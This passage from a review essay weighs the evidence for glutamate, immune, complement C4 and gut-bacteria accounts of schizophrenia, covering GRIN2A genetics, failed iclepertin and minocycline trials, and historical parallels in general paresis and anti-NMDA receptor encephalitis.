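| The striatum makes and releases more dopamine | Patients, from PET scans |

Studies of patients provide evidence for the start and end of the chain, but the evidence that each step causes the next comes largely from animals. Finding weak inhibition in one group of patients and excess dopamine in another does not show that the first caused the second.

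Some of the animal evidence fits well. Harrison and Bannerman review experiments on mice with only one working copy of *Grin2a*, the gene for the NR2A subunit. The brains of these mice produced a weaker gamma response than normal to rhythmic sounds and stronger gamma rhythms during sleep. Researchers have seen both changes in people with schizophrenia. The mice also moved about more and had raised markers of dopamine signalling in the striatum.

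Other results do not fit the circuit account. If NMDA blockers work by silencing parvalbumin cells, mice without NMDA receptors on those cells should respond less to a blocker, because its main target is missing. Harrison and Bannerman report that such mice respond more strongly than normal mice to the blocker MK-801, and that their behaviour varies from study to study. The blocker must therefore be able to act on other cells. The mice may have adapted to growing up without the receptors, so the result does not rule out the circuit account, but Harrison and Bannerman are right to call the step through parvalbumin cells speculative.

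Harrison and Bannerman propose a different route from the same gene. Mice with no working *Grin2a* fail to get used to a place they have just explored, although they perform normally on tests of long-term memory. Harrison and Bannerman suggest that a short-lived form of learning in the hippocampus is impaired, so familiar things keep attracting attention. This resembles Kapur's idea that psychosis begins when unimportant things seem important, but their explanation starts with a failure to habituate. Mice lacking a subunit of another glutamate receptor have the same problem and show signs of excess dopamine. A weak NMDA receptor might therefore raise dopamine even if the parvalbumin step is wrong.

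### What post-mortem tissue can show

Brain tissue from patients who have died provides the most direct evidence about the inhibitory cells. Oatu and colleagues report that researchers have found less GAD67, an enzyme that makes GABA from glutamate, in the prefrontal cortex of people with schizophrenia, and less of the messenger RNA that encodes it. Each parvalbumin cell also contains less messenger RNA. This reduction within each cell suggests that the cells survive but work differently, and we would expect it if they were inhibiting pyramidal cells less.

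The same findings could also be a response to the opposite problem. If pyramidal cells are underactive because they have lost some of the small spines on which they receive excitatory signals, interneurons might make less GABA to keep excitation and inhibition in balance. Low GAD67 would then be compensation, and a drug that restored normal inhibition could make the patient worse. Oatu and colleagues describe mice with less of the protein complex Arp2/3 in the prefrontal cortex that gradually lost spines, and only later developed molecular and behavioural changes resembling schizophrenia.

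Illness and treatment are further confounders. The donors had often been ill for decades, with years of antipsychotic use, smoking and poor health. Researchers can check the effects of medication by giving animals antipsychotics for long periods, but they cannot reproduce decades of schizophrenia in an animal. Post-mortem tissue shows the brain at one moment, usually long after the illness began, so it cannot show which change came first.

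Experiments that directly lower GABA production give only partial support. Oatu and colleagues report that reducing GABA synthesis in mice is not enough to cause a condition like schizophrenia. Mice with only one working copy of the gene for GAD67 were less sociable, and they had fewer parvalbumin cells in the prefrontal cortex when their mothers had been stressed during pregnancy. Low GAD67 might be a contributing cause that does most of its damage in combination with something else.

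### Rare damage to an NMDA receptor gene

The objection about timing applies less to genes, because people inherit their variants or acquire them around conception. Neither illness nor medication can put a damaging variant into every cell of the body.

Singh, Poterba and colleagues (2022), in *Rare coding variants in 10 genes confer substantial risk for schizophrenia*, compared the protein-coding DNA of 24,248 patients and 97,322 controls. They found very rare, clearly damaging variants of *GRIN2A*, the human version of the mouse gene, in 12 patients and two controls. The odds of carrying such a variant were about 24 times as high among patients (odds ratio 24.1), but because only two controls carried one, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 5.36 to 221. Most of the variants cut the protein short, so carriers probably make too little of the subunit. A common variant near the same gene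 raises the odds of schizophrenia by only 5.7%. Singh and colleagues also note that the brain makes much more of this subunit in late childhood and adolescence, shortly before schizophrenia usually appears.

The 12 carriers amount to about one patient in 2,000. About 0.86% of patients had a damaging variant in at least one of the ten genes the study identified. A faulty *GRIN2A* gene therefore cannot explain most cases of schizophrenia, but studying it can show which kinds of damage can cause the disorder.

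Carrying the variant does not determine whether someone develops schizophrenia. If the lifetime risk of schizophrenia is 0.7%, an odds ratio of 24.1 implies a risk of about 15% for carriers, with a confidence interval of 4% to 61%. *GRIN2A null variants confer a high risk for early-onset schizophrenia* (Lemke, Eoli and colleagues, 2025) reports on 84 people whose variants disable one copy of the gene. Eight had a psychotic disorder, 13 had a mood disorder and 12 had an anxiety disorder, and some had more than one of these. Most carriers in the registry had come to doctors' attention because of epilepsy or developmental problems, and many were still children, so these figures are not reliable estimates of lifetime risk. They suggest, however, that the variant's effects extend well beyond schizophrenia.

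Later genetic work has made *GRIN2A* look less central. *Whole-exome sequencing analysis identifies risk genes for schizophrenia* (Chick, Holmans and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 previously identified genes, including *GRIN2A*, in 4,650 new patients and found that truncating variants in the 12 genes, taken together, were more common in patients (odds ratio 4.97). But *Analysis of Rare Coding Variation Identifies New Genetic Contributors to Schizophrenia* (Sealock, Dowd and colleagues, 2026) analysed 87,959 patients, more than three times as many as Singh and colleagues had, and 16 genes passed its strictest statistical threshold. These included six of the ten genes on the 2022 list, but not *GRIN2A* or *GRIA3*, the other glutamate receptor gene on that list.

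A gene can miss that threshold and still affect risk. Initial estimates for genes that barely pass such a threshold tend to be too high, so the true odds ratio for *GRIN2A* is probably below 24. The evidence for the broader glutamate account is stronger than the evidence for this gene. *SP4*, which helps control how much *GRIN2A* a cell uses, remained on the stricter list, and several of the genes affect the connections between nerve cells. But others affect how cells package DNA or break down proteins, so the genetic evidence is not specific to the NMDA receptor.

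### The treatments that failed

If NMDA receptors are too weak, strengthening them should help. Drug developers have mostly avoided imitating glutamate, because overstimulating its receptors can cause seizures and kill nerve cells. A gentler method is to raise glycine or D-serine levels, which makes the receptor respond more readily to the glutamate already there. Lemke and colleagues describe the results of trials of D-serine and a related drug, D-cycloserine, as mixed. Roche's bitopertin raised glycine by blocking the transporter that removes it from the gap between cells, but by 2014 it had failed in large trials against negative symptoms. Eli Lilly's pomaglumetad instead reduces glutamate release, which might calm overactive pyramidal cells. It relieved psychosis in an early trial but failed in later ones, and Lilly stopped developing it for schizophrenia in 2012.

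Boehringer Ingelheim's iclepertin works like bitopertin, but the company intended it to improve cognition. Reuteman-Fowler, Blahova and colleagues (2024) report in *The Phase III CONNEX programme assessing the efficacy and safety of iclepertin* that the drug significantly improved cognition in a 12-week trial of 509 patients. The company then began three larger trials, called CONNEX, in 41 countries.

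*Efficacy and safety of iclepertin for cognitive impairment associated with schizophrenia* (Keefe, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the trials, which randomly assigned patients to iclepertin or placebo for 26 weeks on top of their usual antipsychotic. In total, 1,835 patients took at least one dose. The main measure was a combined score on ten cognitive tests, scaled so that the general population averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10. Patients on iclepertin did better than those on placebo by 0.127 points (95% confidence interval −0.396 to 0.650, p = 0.63). Even the upper end of the interval is less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

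*A phase III randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled parallel group trial* (EU Clinical Trials Register, 2025), the first of the three trials, enrolled patients with an average score of about 29, roughly two standard deviations below the general population. The drug and placebo groups both improved by about 2.2 points, perhaps because they had practised the tests, so without the placebo group the drug would have appeared to work. On an interview about everyday thinking problems, the placebo group improved slightly more than the drug group.

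### What CONNEX refutes

CONNEX is strong evidence against the narrow claim that raising glycine for six months noticeably improves cognition in the average adult patient. Several explanations, some more convincing than others, could reconcile the glutamate account with this result.

The drug may have been poorly suited to the problem. Blahova, Ikezawa and colleagues (2024), in *CONNEX, a Phase III Randomized Trial Program*, explain that iclepertin enhances NMDA signalling by raising glycine levels at the connections between cells. It does so wherever the receptors are, on pyramidal cells as well as interneurons. If the problem is too little inhibition, exciting both kinds of cell may not restore the balance. Glycine also cannot replace receptors that a cell has failed to make. Harrison and Bannerman describe mice whose NR2A subunits lack the tail inside the cell. The receptor channels still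 work, but these mice have the same memory problem as mice with no NR2A at all. If patients have a fault in this inner part of the receptor, making the channel open more easily might not help them.

Treatment may also have come too late. Participants were 35 on average, while most patients fall ill before their early thirties and may have cognitive problems long before. Lemke and colleagues cite evidence that parvalbumin cells mature late in the hippocampus of mice with one working copy of *Grin2a*. If weak NMDA signalling damages these circuits as they mature, strengthening the receptors in a 35-year-old may not repair them. This is plausible, but only a trial in much younger people could test it, and most adolescents whom doctors consider at risk never develop schizophrenia.

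A trial has already produced evidence against another possible explanation for iclepertin's failure. *Development of the novel GlyT1 inhibitor, iclepertin (BI 425809)* describes the idea that a drug for cognition works only if patients also exercise their minds, which many patients with schizophrenia have little opportunity to do. The company tested this by combining iclepertin with computerised training at home. *Efficacy and safety of iclepertin (BI 425809) with adjunctive computerized cognitive training* reports no difference from placebo after 12 weeks.

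The patients may not share one mechanism. If a tenth of them had weak NMDA receptors and only they responded, the upper end of the CONNEX interval would still allow those patients an average gain of 6.5 points, a large improvement. If half of the patients responded, the limit would be 1.3 points. The trials are therefore strong evidence against a benefit in most patients, but they provide little evidence against a benefit in a few.

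Lemke and colleagues offer the first hints of such a group. Four carriers of disabling *GRIN2A* variants took L-serine, which the brain converts to D-serine, and all four improved in some way. One stopped hallucinating, another no longer had paranoid symptoms, and for a third the recorded benefit was fewer seizures. These cases justify a trial, but they can't replace one because there was no placebo group and the doctors and families knew about the treatment. Recruiting for a trial would be hard. In *Pharmacologic and genetic evidence converge on mechanisms of psychotic illness*, researchers searched the DNA of about 30,000 people in a US health system and found one carrier with a diagnosis of schizophrenia.

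Each of these explanations is reasonable, but a theory is hard to refute if its supporters can attribute every failure to the drug, the patients' age or the mix of patients. Bitopertin and iclepertin both had encouraging early results and then failed in much larger trials. It is now unlikely that most adult patients remain cognitively impaired because of weak NMDA signalling that extra glycine could correct. Weak signalling may have helped to cause the illness years earlier, or may still matter in a minority of patients.

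### Rivals or parts of one chain

The two accounts of psychosis are compatible, because the dopamine excess can be the final common pathway and weak NMDA signalling one of several causes that lead to it. Mouse experiments support at least this general pattern. *Meta-analysis of the brain transcriptomes of multiple genetic mouse models of schizophrenia* compares mice with different risk genes and reports disturbed gene activity in the thalamus and in the striatum, where the dopamine excess appears in patients.

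For negative and cognitive symptoms, the glutamate explanation is more of a rival to the dopamine one. If badly timed firing in pyramidal cells impairs memory directly, these symptoms arise by a route that bypasses striatal dopamine, which would explain why D2 blockers do so little for them. The ketamine experiments favour such a route, though the failure of iclepertin does not support it.

Ketamine also gives reason to doubt that all psychosis depends on dopamine. In 1999 Krystal and colleagues gave healthy volunteers haloperidol, a strong D2 blocker, before ketamine. The haloperidol reduced some of the cognitive problems but did not prevent the psychotic symptoms. If ketamine caused those symptoms by raising dopamine in the striatum, haloperidol should have weakened them. Ketamine psychosis may differ from schizophrenia, in which D2 blockers do help many patients, but the result shows that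 psychotic symptoms can arise even when D2 receptors are blocked.

The present evidence best fits a chain from glutamate through dopamine to psychosis in some patients. Glutamate also seems to affect thinking without involving dopamine, and perhaps has a second route to psychosis. Carriers of damaging *GRIN2A* variants could provide a test, because researchers know where at least one of their problems began. Researchers could scan them before and after a treatment that strengthens NMDA signalling, as they could with xanomeline. If dopamine synthesis and release are raised at first and fall as the carriers' hallucinations subside, the glutamate and dopamine accounts describe one chain. If the hallucinations subside but dopamine stays high or was normal to begin with, glutamate has its own route to psychosis, at least in these patients.

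## Immune and gut-bacteria accounts: associations in search of a direction

Few patients carry a damaged *GRIN2A* gene, so if weak NMDA signalling or excess dopamine contributes to most cases of schizophrenia, something else usually causes that weakness or excess. Many researchers suspect the immune system, and some look for an earlier cause in gut bacteria.

"The immune hypothesis" covers at least four claims. Infection or immune activation before birth may raise the risk of schizophrenia. Patients may have more inflammation in their blood. The brain's own immune cells, the microglia, may be overactive. An immune protein called C4 may cause the brain to lose some of its synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Evidence for one claim is not necessarily evidence for the others. An immune gene can affect synapses without inflammation, and smoking can cause inflammation in a patient's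 blood.

### Infection before birth

The first claim began in 1988, when Mednick and colleagues reported more schizophrenia among Finns whose mothers were pregnant during the 1957 influenza pandemic. According to *Schizophrenia and Influenza at the Centenary of the 1918-1919 Spanish Influenza Pandemic*, some later studies with larger samples and more accurate diagnoses did not find this increase. A 2010 review still put the odds ratio at 3.0 and attributed 14% of schizophrenia to maternal influenza.

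*Maternal Immune Activation and the Development of Dopaminergic Neurotransmission of the Offspring* explains that researchers in these early studies counted people as exposed based on their date of birth, without knowing whether their mothers had been ill. Stored blood can help, but dating an infection reliably requires two samples taken 10 to 20 days apart. In *The serological evidence for maternal influenza as risk factor for psychosis*, Selten and Termorshuizen (2016) pooled the one blood-based study of schizophrenia with eight negative studies of the 1957 pandemic. The blood-based study had too little weight to affect the result, and they judged the evidence for influenza as a risk factor insufficient. Their judgment is fair, but it does not refute the link, because the eight negative studies also relied on birth dates, and counting unexposed people as exposed tends to hide a real effect.

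Estimates of the risk from infections of all kinds have shrunk. *Neuroinflammation and schizophrenia* cites a 2013 review that gave a two- to fivefold increase in risk, and a 2021 analysis of 23 studies that gave an odds ratio of 1.25 for psychosis (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 1.41). *Synergistic pathways to psychosis* notes that many infections do not seem to cross the placenta. Researchers therefore suspect the mother's immune response, especially the signalling proteins called cytokines. Experiments on pregnant rodents support this, since activating the mother's immune system can alter the offspring's brain and behaviour. In one study of rats, it thinned the offspring's cortex. But animal experiments cannot measure how often an ordinary human infection does such harm.

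Differences between families could produce an odds ratio as small as 1.25. *Thirty risk factors found during and after pregnancy for children developing psychosis*, from Neuroscience News, reprints the abstract of a meta-analysis of 152 studies. It gives an odds ratio of 7.61 for people whose mothers had psychosis and 4.60 for those whose mothers had any psychiatric disorder. If infection has no effect and 1% of uninfected mothers have psychosis, about 5% of infected mothers would need to have it to produce the association, which seems too many. But if we count all psychiatric disorders and assume a rate of 10% in uninfected mothers, a rate of 19% in infected mothers would be enough. That is a large gap, but smaller differences in smoking, poverty and health could together have the same effect.

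PsychiatryOnline (2016) describes a study in which Swedish researchers followed almost two million people. Children whose mothers had infections before or, particularly, during pregnancy were more likely to go to hospital with infections. Having an infection both before birth and in childhood raised the risk of psychosis by more than the separate effects would predict, so the two may act together to cause some cases. But infections before pregnancy cannot reach the fetus, so some of these families may simply be more prone to infection.

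Poor defences against infection could matter more than inflammation. *Early life immune environment and risk of psychiatric disorders*, a summary of work at Karolinska Institutet, reports a higher risk of schizophrenia in people born with low levels of certain immune markers.

### Inflammation in the blood

Pillinger and colleagues (2019) pooled studies of 1,263 people in their first psychotic episode who had never taken antipsychotics. These patients had higher levels of the cytokine IL-6 than healthy people, with an effect size of about 0.6. Gong and colleagues also report abnormal markers in untreated patients. Antipsychotics therefore cannot explain all of the association, though Gong and colleagues report that the size and direction of the differences vary with stage of illness and treatment.

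But they are only one confounder. Smoking raises inflammatory markers, and fat tissue releases IL-6. Someone in a first episode may also have slept badly and been under severe stress for weeks, so psychosis could be raising IL-6 rather than IL-6 causing psychosis.

Mendelian randomization can test the direction. Researchers find genetic variants that raise or lower a suspected cause, then check whether people with those variants get the disease more often. Parents pass on their variants more or less at random, and illness cannot change them, so the comparison should be largely free of the effects of smoking, weight and treatment. Hartwig and colleagues (2017) did this for C-reactive protein (CRP), which doctors commonly measure to detect inflammation. Each genetically predicted doubling of CRP was associated with a slightly lower risk of schizophrenia (odds ratio 0.90, 95% confidence interval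 0.84 to 0.97). If high CRP caused schizophrenia, the odds ratio should have been above 1, although CRP is only one marker and a higher genetic level may help the body fight infection.

### Microglia that may not be overactive

Microglia clear away dead cells and debris in the brain and help remove synapses as it develops. Researchers look for overactive microglia in post-mortem tissue or with PET scans of the protein TSPO, whose levels rise in microglia during some kinds of inflammation.

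Brain scans measuring TSPO in schizophrenia have given conflicting results. Faustmann, Corvace and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of antipsychotic drugs on microglia-mediated neuroinflammation in schizophrenia*, list two studies that found raised TSPO in medicated patients and one that found lowered TSPO. The drugs may affect the scan directly, since clozapine raised TSPO binding in rats. Plavén-Sigray and colleagues (2018) combined individual data from 75 patients and 77 healthy people and found less TSPO in patients, by roughly half a standard deviation in the frontal cortex. TSPO also occurs in cells other than microglia, so this result does not show that microglia are underactive either.

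Some post-mortem studies have found denser or more reactive microglia in people with schizophrenia, but gene activity doesn't match these findings. *Microglia and neuroinflammation* describes a comparison of prefrontal tissue from 72 patients and 69 controls. Even in the patients with high inflammation, most microglial genes were as active as in controls or less active. But markers of macrophages, related immune cells that can enter the brain from the blood, were higher. Researchers would therefore have to establish that microglia are overactive in patients before asking whether this causes schizophrenia.

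### From extra C4 genes to lost synapses

The fourth claim has the best evidence about direction because it is based on genetics. The strongest common genetic association with schizophrenia is in a part of chromosome 6 that contains many immune genes. *Schizophrenia risk from complex variation of complement component 4* (Sekar, Bialas and colleagues, 2016) traced much of this association to C4, a protein of the complement system, which marks microbes and debris for removal.

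The C4 gene has two versions, C4A and C4B. The people Sekar and colleagues examined had zero to five copies of C4A and zero to three of C4B. In brain tissue from 245 donors, those with more copies of C4A tended to have more C4A RNA, the molecule that cells copy from a gene to make its protein. The team then used nearby DNA markers to estimate C4 copies and brain expression in 28,799 patients and 35,986 controls.

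Schizophrenia risk rose with predicted C4A expression across the four common arrangements of the C4 genes, and the riskiest arrangement had a relative risk of 1.27 compared with the least risky. Each arrangement carried a similar risk regardless of the surrounding DNA, which makes a neighbouring gene a less likely explanation. This is good evidence that C4A contributes to schizophrenia, though its effect is small. A relative risk of 1.27 would raise a lifetime risk of 0.7% to about 0.9%.

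Patients also seem to have more C4A than other people. Sekar and colleagues found 1.4 times as much C4A RNA in brain tissue from 35 patients as in tissue from 70 other people. The ratio was still 1.3 after they adjusted for the patients' extra gene copies, so most of the difference must have come from something else, perhaps the illness or its treatment.

*Cerebrospinal fluid concentration of complement component 4A is increased* reports a similar excess near the start of the illness. The median concentration in spinal fluid was 0.41 units in first-episode patients who developed schizophrenia, 0.29 in those who did not, and 0.28 in healthy people. Again, the patients' genes could not account for the whole difference. IL-6 and another cytokine, IL-1β, made neurons grown from patients' cells produce more C4A RNA. Inflammation might therefore act partly through C4A, although the estimated correlation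 between IL-1β and C4A in spinal fluid was imprecise (0.39, with a confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.68).

Sekar and colleagues studied mice to find out what C4 does to synapses. Early in life, a mouse's brain removes surplus connections from its eyes, a process called pruning. Mice without C4 kept more overlap between the inputs from the two eyes, which suggests that they had pruned less. But this experiment tested the absence of C4 in the visual system, whereas the theory of schizophrenia concerns too much C4A in the cortex.

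Yilmaz and colleagues (2020) tested that more directly in *Overexpression of schizophrenia susceptibility factor human complement C4A promotes excessive synaptic loss* by giving mice extra human C4A. These mice had fewer cortical synapses, and their microglia had engulfed more synaptic material. But mice with no C4 had normal numbers of cortical synapses, so the cortex does not seem to need C4 for ordinary pruning.

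Gockel, Nieves-Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Schizophrenia-associated complement C4 impairs synaptic connectivity*, cast doubt on the engulfment step. They made some neurons in the frontal cortex of mice produce extra mouse C4. These neurons had 16.5% fewer of the spines that receive excitatory signals. The loss did not occur in mice without CR3, a complement receptor that only microglia carry in the brain. Both results fit excessive pruning, but the microglia had not engulfed more synaptic material, and they moved less and touched synapses less often. In earlier work, the same group found that extra C4 slowed both the formation and the removal of spines. C4 may therefore reduce synapses mainly by slowing the formation of new ones.

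The two teams used different forms of C4 and produced it in different ways, so both results may be correct. Gockel and colleagues also found weaker NMDA receptor signalling in neurons with extra C4, which would make extra C4 a cause of the weak signalling described in the glutamate account, at least in mice.

In patients, most of the chain is inferred. PET scans with a synaptic marker suggest that patients have fewer synapses, but the scans cannot show what removed them or kept them from forming. *Microglia-neuron interactions in schizophrenia* finds no direct evidence from patients that complement causes excessive pruning. The Disorder Mechanisms Knowledge Base, an online catalogue of disease mechanisms, cites post-mortem data in which complement activators peak in toddlers and decline in the teenage years. These data make adolescence seem a less likely time for such pruning, even though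 the cortex loses many synapses then and schizophrenia often follows. The catalogue also finds no direct evidence that lost synapses lead to excess dopamine.

### Trials of immune treatments

If inflammation keeps schizophrenia going, reducing the inflammation should help. Minocycline, an antibiotic that also reduces the activity of microglia in laboratory experiments, looked promising in early trials. Deakin and colleagues (2018) then added minocycline or placebo for a year to the usual treatment of 207 people in Britain who had recently developed psychosis. Negative symptoms differed between the groups by 0.19 points on a scale from 7 to 49 (95% confidence interval −1.23 to 0.85, p = 0.73).

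This is a clear null result for minocycline, but weaker evidence against a role for inflammation, because the drug did not change IL-6 in the blood either. If a treatment does not reduce inflammation, a trial of it cannot show what reducing inflammation would do. Girgis and colleagues (2018) tested tocilizumab, an antibody that blocks the IL-6 receptor, and found no benefit, though with only 36 patients they could have missed a moderate one.

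Perhaps anti-inflammatory drugs help only patients with inflammation. Weiser and colleagues (2021) ran two trials of aspirin, with 200 and 160 patients, and admitted only people with raised CRP to the second. Aspirin did no better than placebo in either. In a more encouraging trial, Weickert and colleagues (2024) gave 27 patients with raised inflammatory markers an injection of either placebo or canakinumab, an antibody that blocks IL-1β. Canakinumab lowered CRP and improved positive symptoms. A few unusual patients can decide the outcome of a trial this small, so it needs repeating on a much larger scale. If the benefit held up, it would show that inflammation contributes to symptoms in some patients, though not that it started their illness.

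The Disorder Mechanisms Knowledge Base lists no trial in schizophrenia of a drug that targets complement, so the immune claim with the best genetic evidence has not been tested in this way.

### The gut-bacteria account

In the gut-bacteria account, an altered mix of bacteria weakens the lining of the gut, and bacterial molecules leak into the blood. These molecules provoke inflammation, which spreads to the brain or changes the chemicals that reach it. One proposed route involves tryptophan, which comes from food. The body converts some of it to kynurenic acid, which can block NMDA receptors.

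Most of the human evidence comes from comparing patients with healthy people. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The role of the microbiota-gut-brain axis in schizophrenia*, describe less diverse gut bacteria in patients, with more *Lactobacillus* and less *Prevotella*. Zheng and colleagues (2019) found that a panel of five bacterial families could partly tell patients from controls. Given one patient and one control, the panel would rank the patient as more likely to be ill about 77% of the time.

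Such differences can arise without any effect of bacteria on the brain. Suppose a bacterium lives in 40% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers, whatever their mental health. If 60% of patients and 20% of controls smoke, researchers will find it in 32% of patients and 24% of controls. Diet could produce a difference in the same way, especially if negative symptoms stop people from cooking. Body weight is correlated with both gut bacteria and inflammation, and many antipsychotics cause weight gain.

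Antipsychotics can also act on bacteria directly. Maier and colleagues (2018) tested more than 1,000 marketed drugs on 40 strains of gut bacteria. About a quarter of the drugs that act on human cells stopped at least one strain from growing, and antipsychotics were especially likely to do so. Researchers can study unmedicated patients or adjust for smoking and weight, but diet is hard to measure well. Adjusting for weight could also hide part of a real effect if bacteria affect the brain partly by changing body weight.

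Mendelian randomization should help here too, but it needs genetic variants that reliably affect the bacteria. Kurilshikov and colleagues (2021) searched the DNA of 18,340 people and found only one region that passed their strictest threshold. It contains the gene for digesting milk sugar and affects *Bifidobacterium*. Because this gene also affects whether people drink milk, even this region may not isolate the effect of the bacteria. Later analyses have often used much weaker variants and tested nearly 200 bacterial groups. At the usual 5% threshold, about ten groups would appear to affect schizophrenia by chance, so a list of a few "causal" bacteria is weak evidence unless the results remain significant after correction for the number of tests and are replicated in new data.

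### What a transplant into mice can show

In the most striking experiments, researchers transplanted gut bacteria from patients with schizophrenia into mice. Zheng and colleagues used germ-free mice, which are raised without any bacteria. These mice were more active, startled more easily and had less glutamate in the hippocampus than mice that received bacteria from healthy people. Zhu and colleagues (2020) used bacteria from patients who were not taking antipsychotics. The mice that received these bacteria were also overactive, learned and remembered less well, and showed changes in the kynurenic acid pathway.

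These experiments are interventions, so they can show that the transplanted material affects a mouse, but not that the bacteria made the donor ill. A man who becomes psychotic might stop cooking and live on cigarettes and fast food, which would change his gut bacteria. If those bacteria make a mouse overactive, the experiment has detected an effect of his illness. The result would be the same if the bacteria had helped to cause the illness, because the researchers collected the sample after he fell ill.

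The choice of animals and donors adds to the uncertainty. Overactivity in mice is not the same as delusions in people, and many drugs and brain injuries also make mice overactive. Wang, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *Diet, gut microbiota, and the gut-brain axis*, note that germ-free mice have abnormal microglia, so they may react unusually to a transplant. The number of donors also matters more than the number of mice, because thirty mice given bacteria from three patients provide evidence about only three patients.

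Walter and colleagues (2020) reviewed 38 studies in which researchers transplanted human gut bacteria into rodents, covering many different diseases. In 36 of the studies, the researchers reported that at least one feature of the disease had transferred to the rodents. Walter and colleagues found this rate implausibly high. If a test is positive for nearly every disease, it does little to distinguish the diseases that gut bacteria cause from those they do not.

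Changing the bacteria in patients is a more direct test. Dickerson and colleagues (2014) gave a probiotic or placebo to 65 outpatients for 14 weeks. Psychiatric symptoms did not differ between the groups, although bowel problems were less common with the probiotic. The trial tested only one probiotic, but no large trial has yet shown that changing gut bacteria relieves schizophrenia. Wang and colleagues call the evidence for this disorder mostly preclinical or early-stage.

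### Unequal evidence in equal lists

The claims differ widely in how much evidence shows that the suspected cause produces the illness.

| Claim | Best evidence | Main weakness | Causal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher C4A expression raises risk | Risk follows genetically predicted expression | Small effect | Strong |
| Infection before birth raises risk | Exposure comes first; animal experiments | Families may differ in other ways | Moderate |
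| Extra C4A removes synapses in patients | Mouse experiments; fewer synapses in patients | Nobody has observed the chain in people | Limited |
| Inflammation in the blood causes symptoms | Raised markers before treatment; one small selected trial | Larger trials failed; CRP genetics point the other way | Weak |
| Overactive microglia cause symptoms | Some scans and post-mortem tissue | Other scans and tissue show no overactivity | Weak |
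| Gut bacteria cause schizophrenia | Patient comparisons; transplants into mice | Illness, diet and drugs also change bacteria | Weak |

These differences are hard to see in a review that gives each hypothesis its own heading, diagram and list of possible treatments. Su and colleagues conclude that their findings "demonstrate that gut microbiota dysbiosis contributes to the pathophysiology of schizophrenia", although much of the human evidence consists of comparisons between patients and healthy people. They also say that the case of one man who improved on a drug that alters bile acids underscores its "safety and efficacy". There was no placebo comparison, so he might have improved without the drug.

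Their table of complement findings has a similar problem. Seven studies compared levels of C1q, another complement protein, in patients and healthy people. Four found higher levels in patients, two found lower levels and one found no difference. Two of the entries under C4 are about mice engineered to make extra C4A, and the recorded result is that the mice had more C4A. These entries look like the ones for patients but give no evidence of whether patients have more C4.

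Reviewers can also join weak claims into a chain. Sfera, Jafri and colleagues (2026), in *Schizophrenia as a Disorder of Biological Barriers*, propose that a leaky gut lets bacterial molecules into the blood, that these activate microglia, and that the microglia destroy healthy neurons and synapses. They cite evidence for each step, but every added step is another chance for the account to be wrong, even if the extra evidence makes it seem better supported. If four independent steps each had a 70% chance of being true, the whole chain would have a 24% chance.

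Counting papers doesn't solve the problem. The Disorder Mechanisms Knowledge Base lists the evidence balance as "5 support" for the complement hypothesis and "2 support 2 refute" for its combined dopamine and glutamate model. Complement is ahead by that count, but scans have shown the dopamine excess in patients, while nobody has observed complement removing patients' synapses. The papers supporting complement include a genetic study, a mouse experiment and a study of patients' cells, which address different links in the proposed causal chain. The catalogue's notes are more cautious than these counts and include a proposal for a study that would test the links together. Researchers would follow young people with different C4 genes and repeatedly measure their complement activity, synapses and dopamine, to see whether the changes occur in the predicted order before some participants develop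 psychosis.

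## One disease, several diseases, or many small causes

The dopamine, glutamate and immune findings could fit together in three ways. Schizophrenia may be one disease with a final common pathway. It may be several diseases that look alike. Or each patient may have a different mixture of many small causes, with no clear line between kinds of patient. People who expect several diseases can point to two conditions that doctors once took for ordinary madness and later traced each to a specific cause.

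### General paresis

General paresis, also called general paralysis of the insane, often began with a change of personality, then progressed to mania or delusions, dementia, paralysis and death. In *Malaria therapy for neurosyphilis at Mont Park Hospital for the insane*, Clayton (2025) reports that around 1900 it could account for a fifth of men's admissions to asylums, and that about 80% of patients died within four years.

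Many patients with general paralysis had had syphilis years earlier, but doctors disagreed about whether it was the cause. *The Pathology of General Paralysis of the Insane* (1906) summarises lectures by W. Ford Robertson, who ran the laboratory of the Scottish asylums. He saw growing doubt that syphilis was the cause and blamed bacterial poisoning that probably began in the gut. According to Bullen (1907), in *Psychiatry*, Robertson and a colleague reported large numbers of a diphtheria-like bacillus in patients' airways and digestive tracts. They thought syphilis, heavy drinking and too much protein only made people more susceptible to infection by it.

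Drugs that cleared up other signs of syphilis did nothing for general paresis, which also misled many doctors into concluding that syphilis made people susceptible to the disease but was no longer active in it. *The Passing of Parasyphilis* (1914) describes how that view collapsed. Researchers had identified the syphilis bacterium, a corkscrew-shaped organism called a spirochete, in 1905. In 1913, as *Syphilis, blanchiment and French colonial medicine in sub-Saharan Africa* recounts, Hideyo Noguchi and Joseph Moore saw it in the brains of patients who had died. Noguchi eventually found it in 48 of 200 cases. The organisms were sparse and hard to find, so their apparent absence from the other 152 cases was weak evidence against syphilis as the cause.

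Knowing the cause did not immediately lead to a cure. The Viennese psychiatrist Julius Wagner-Jauregg had begun infecting patients with malaria in 1917, hoping that fever would help, and won the Nobel Prize for it ten years later. He claimed full remission in 50% to 85% of patients. Clayton compared similar claims by an Australian psychiatrist, Reginald Ellery, with the hospital's records. Ellery reported that 76% of 90 patients had improved and that none had died of the treatment. The records were less favourable, and at least four patients had died of a dangerous malaria strain shortly before he began that series. He had also started to include patients with milder forms of syphilis of the nervous system. Ellery reported some remission even in all four patients to whom he gave only quinine, the drug that ends malaria. Penicillin, which kills the bacterium, had replaced the fever treatment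 by the 1950s. It can stop the disease but cannot restore brain tissue already destroyed by the infection.

Syphilis is a necessary but not sufficient cause of general paresis, since fewer than one in ten people with untreated syphilis developed general paresis. Even in psychiatry's best example of a single cause, other factors determined which infected people developed the disease.

### Anti-NMDA receptor encephalitis

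In 2005 researchers described four young women with psychotic symptoms and antibodies against an unknown protein on the surface of nerve cells. Two years later the neurologist Josep Dalmau and colleagues identified the protein as the NMDA receptor. Eleven of the twelve women they studied had a teratoma of the ovary, a tumour that can contain nerve tissue, so an immune attack on the tumour could spread to the brain. Herpes infection of the brain can also trigger this autoimmune disease, but doctors find no trigger in more than half of patients.

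*Autoimmune neuropsychiatric disorders manifesting with psychosis* (Cabrera-Maqueda, Planagumà and colleagues, 2025) explains that the antibodies tie receptors together, and the nerve cell then pulls the receptors inside. Mice that received patients' antibodies lost receptors, remembered less and behaved abnormally, but recovered once the antibodies cleared. When researchers injected the antibodies into the frontal cortex of mice, the parvalbumin cells lost the most excitability. This last result supports the most speculative step in the glutamate account, at least for this disease.

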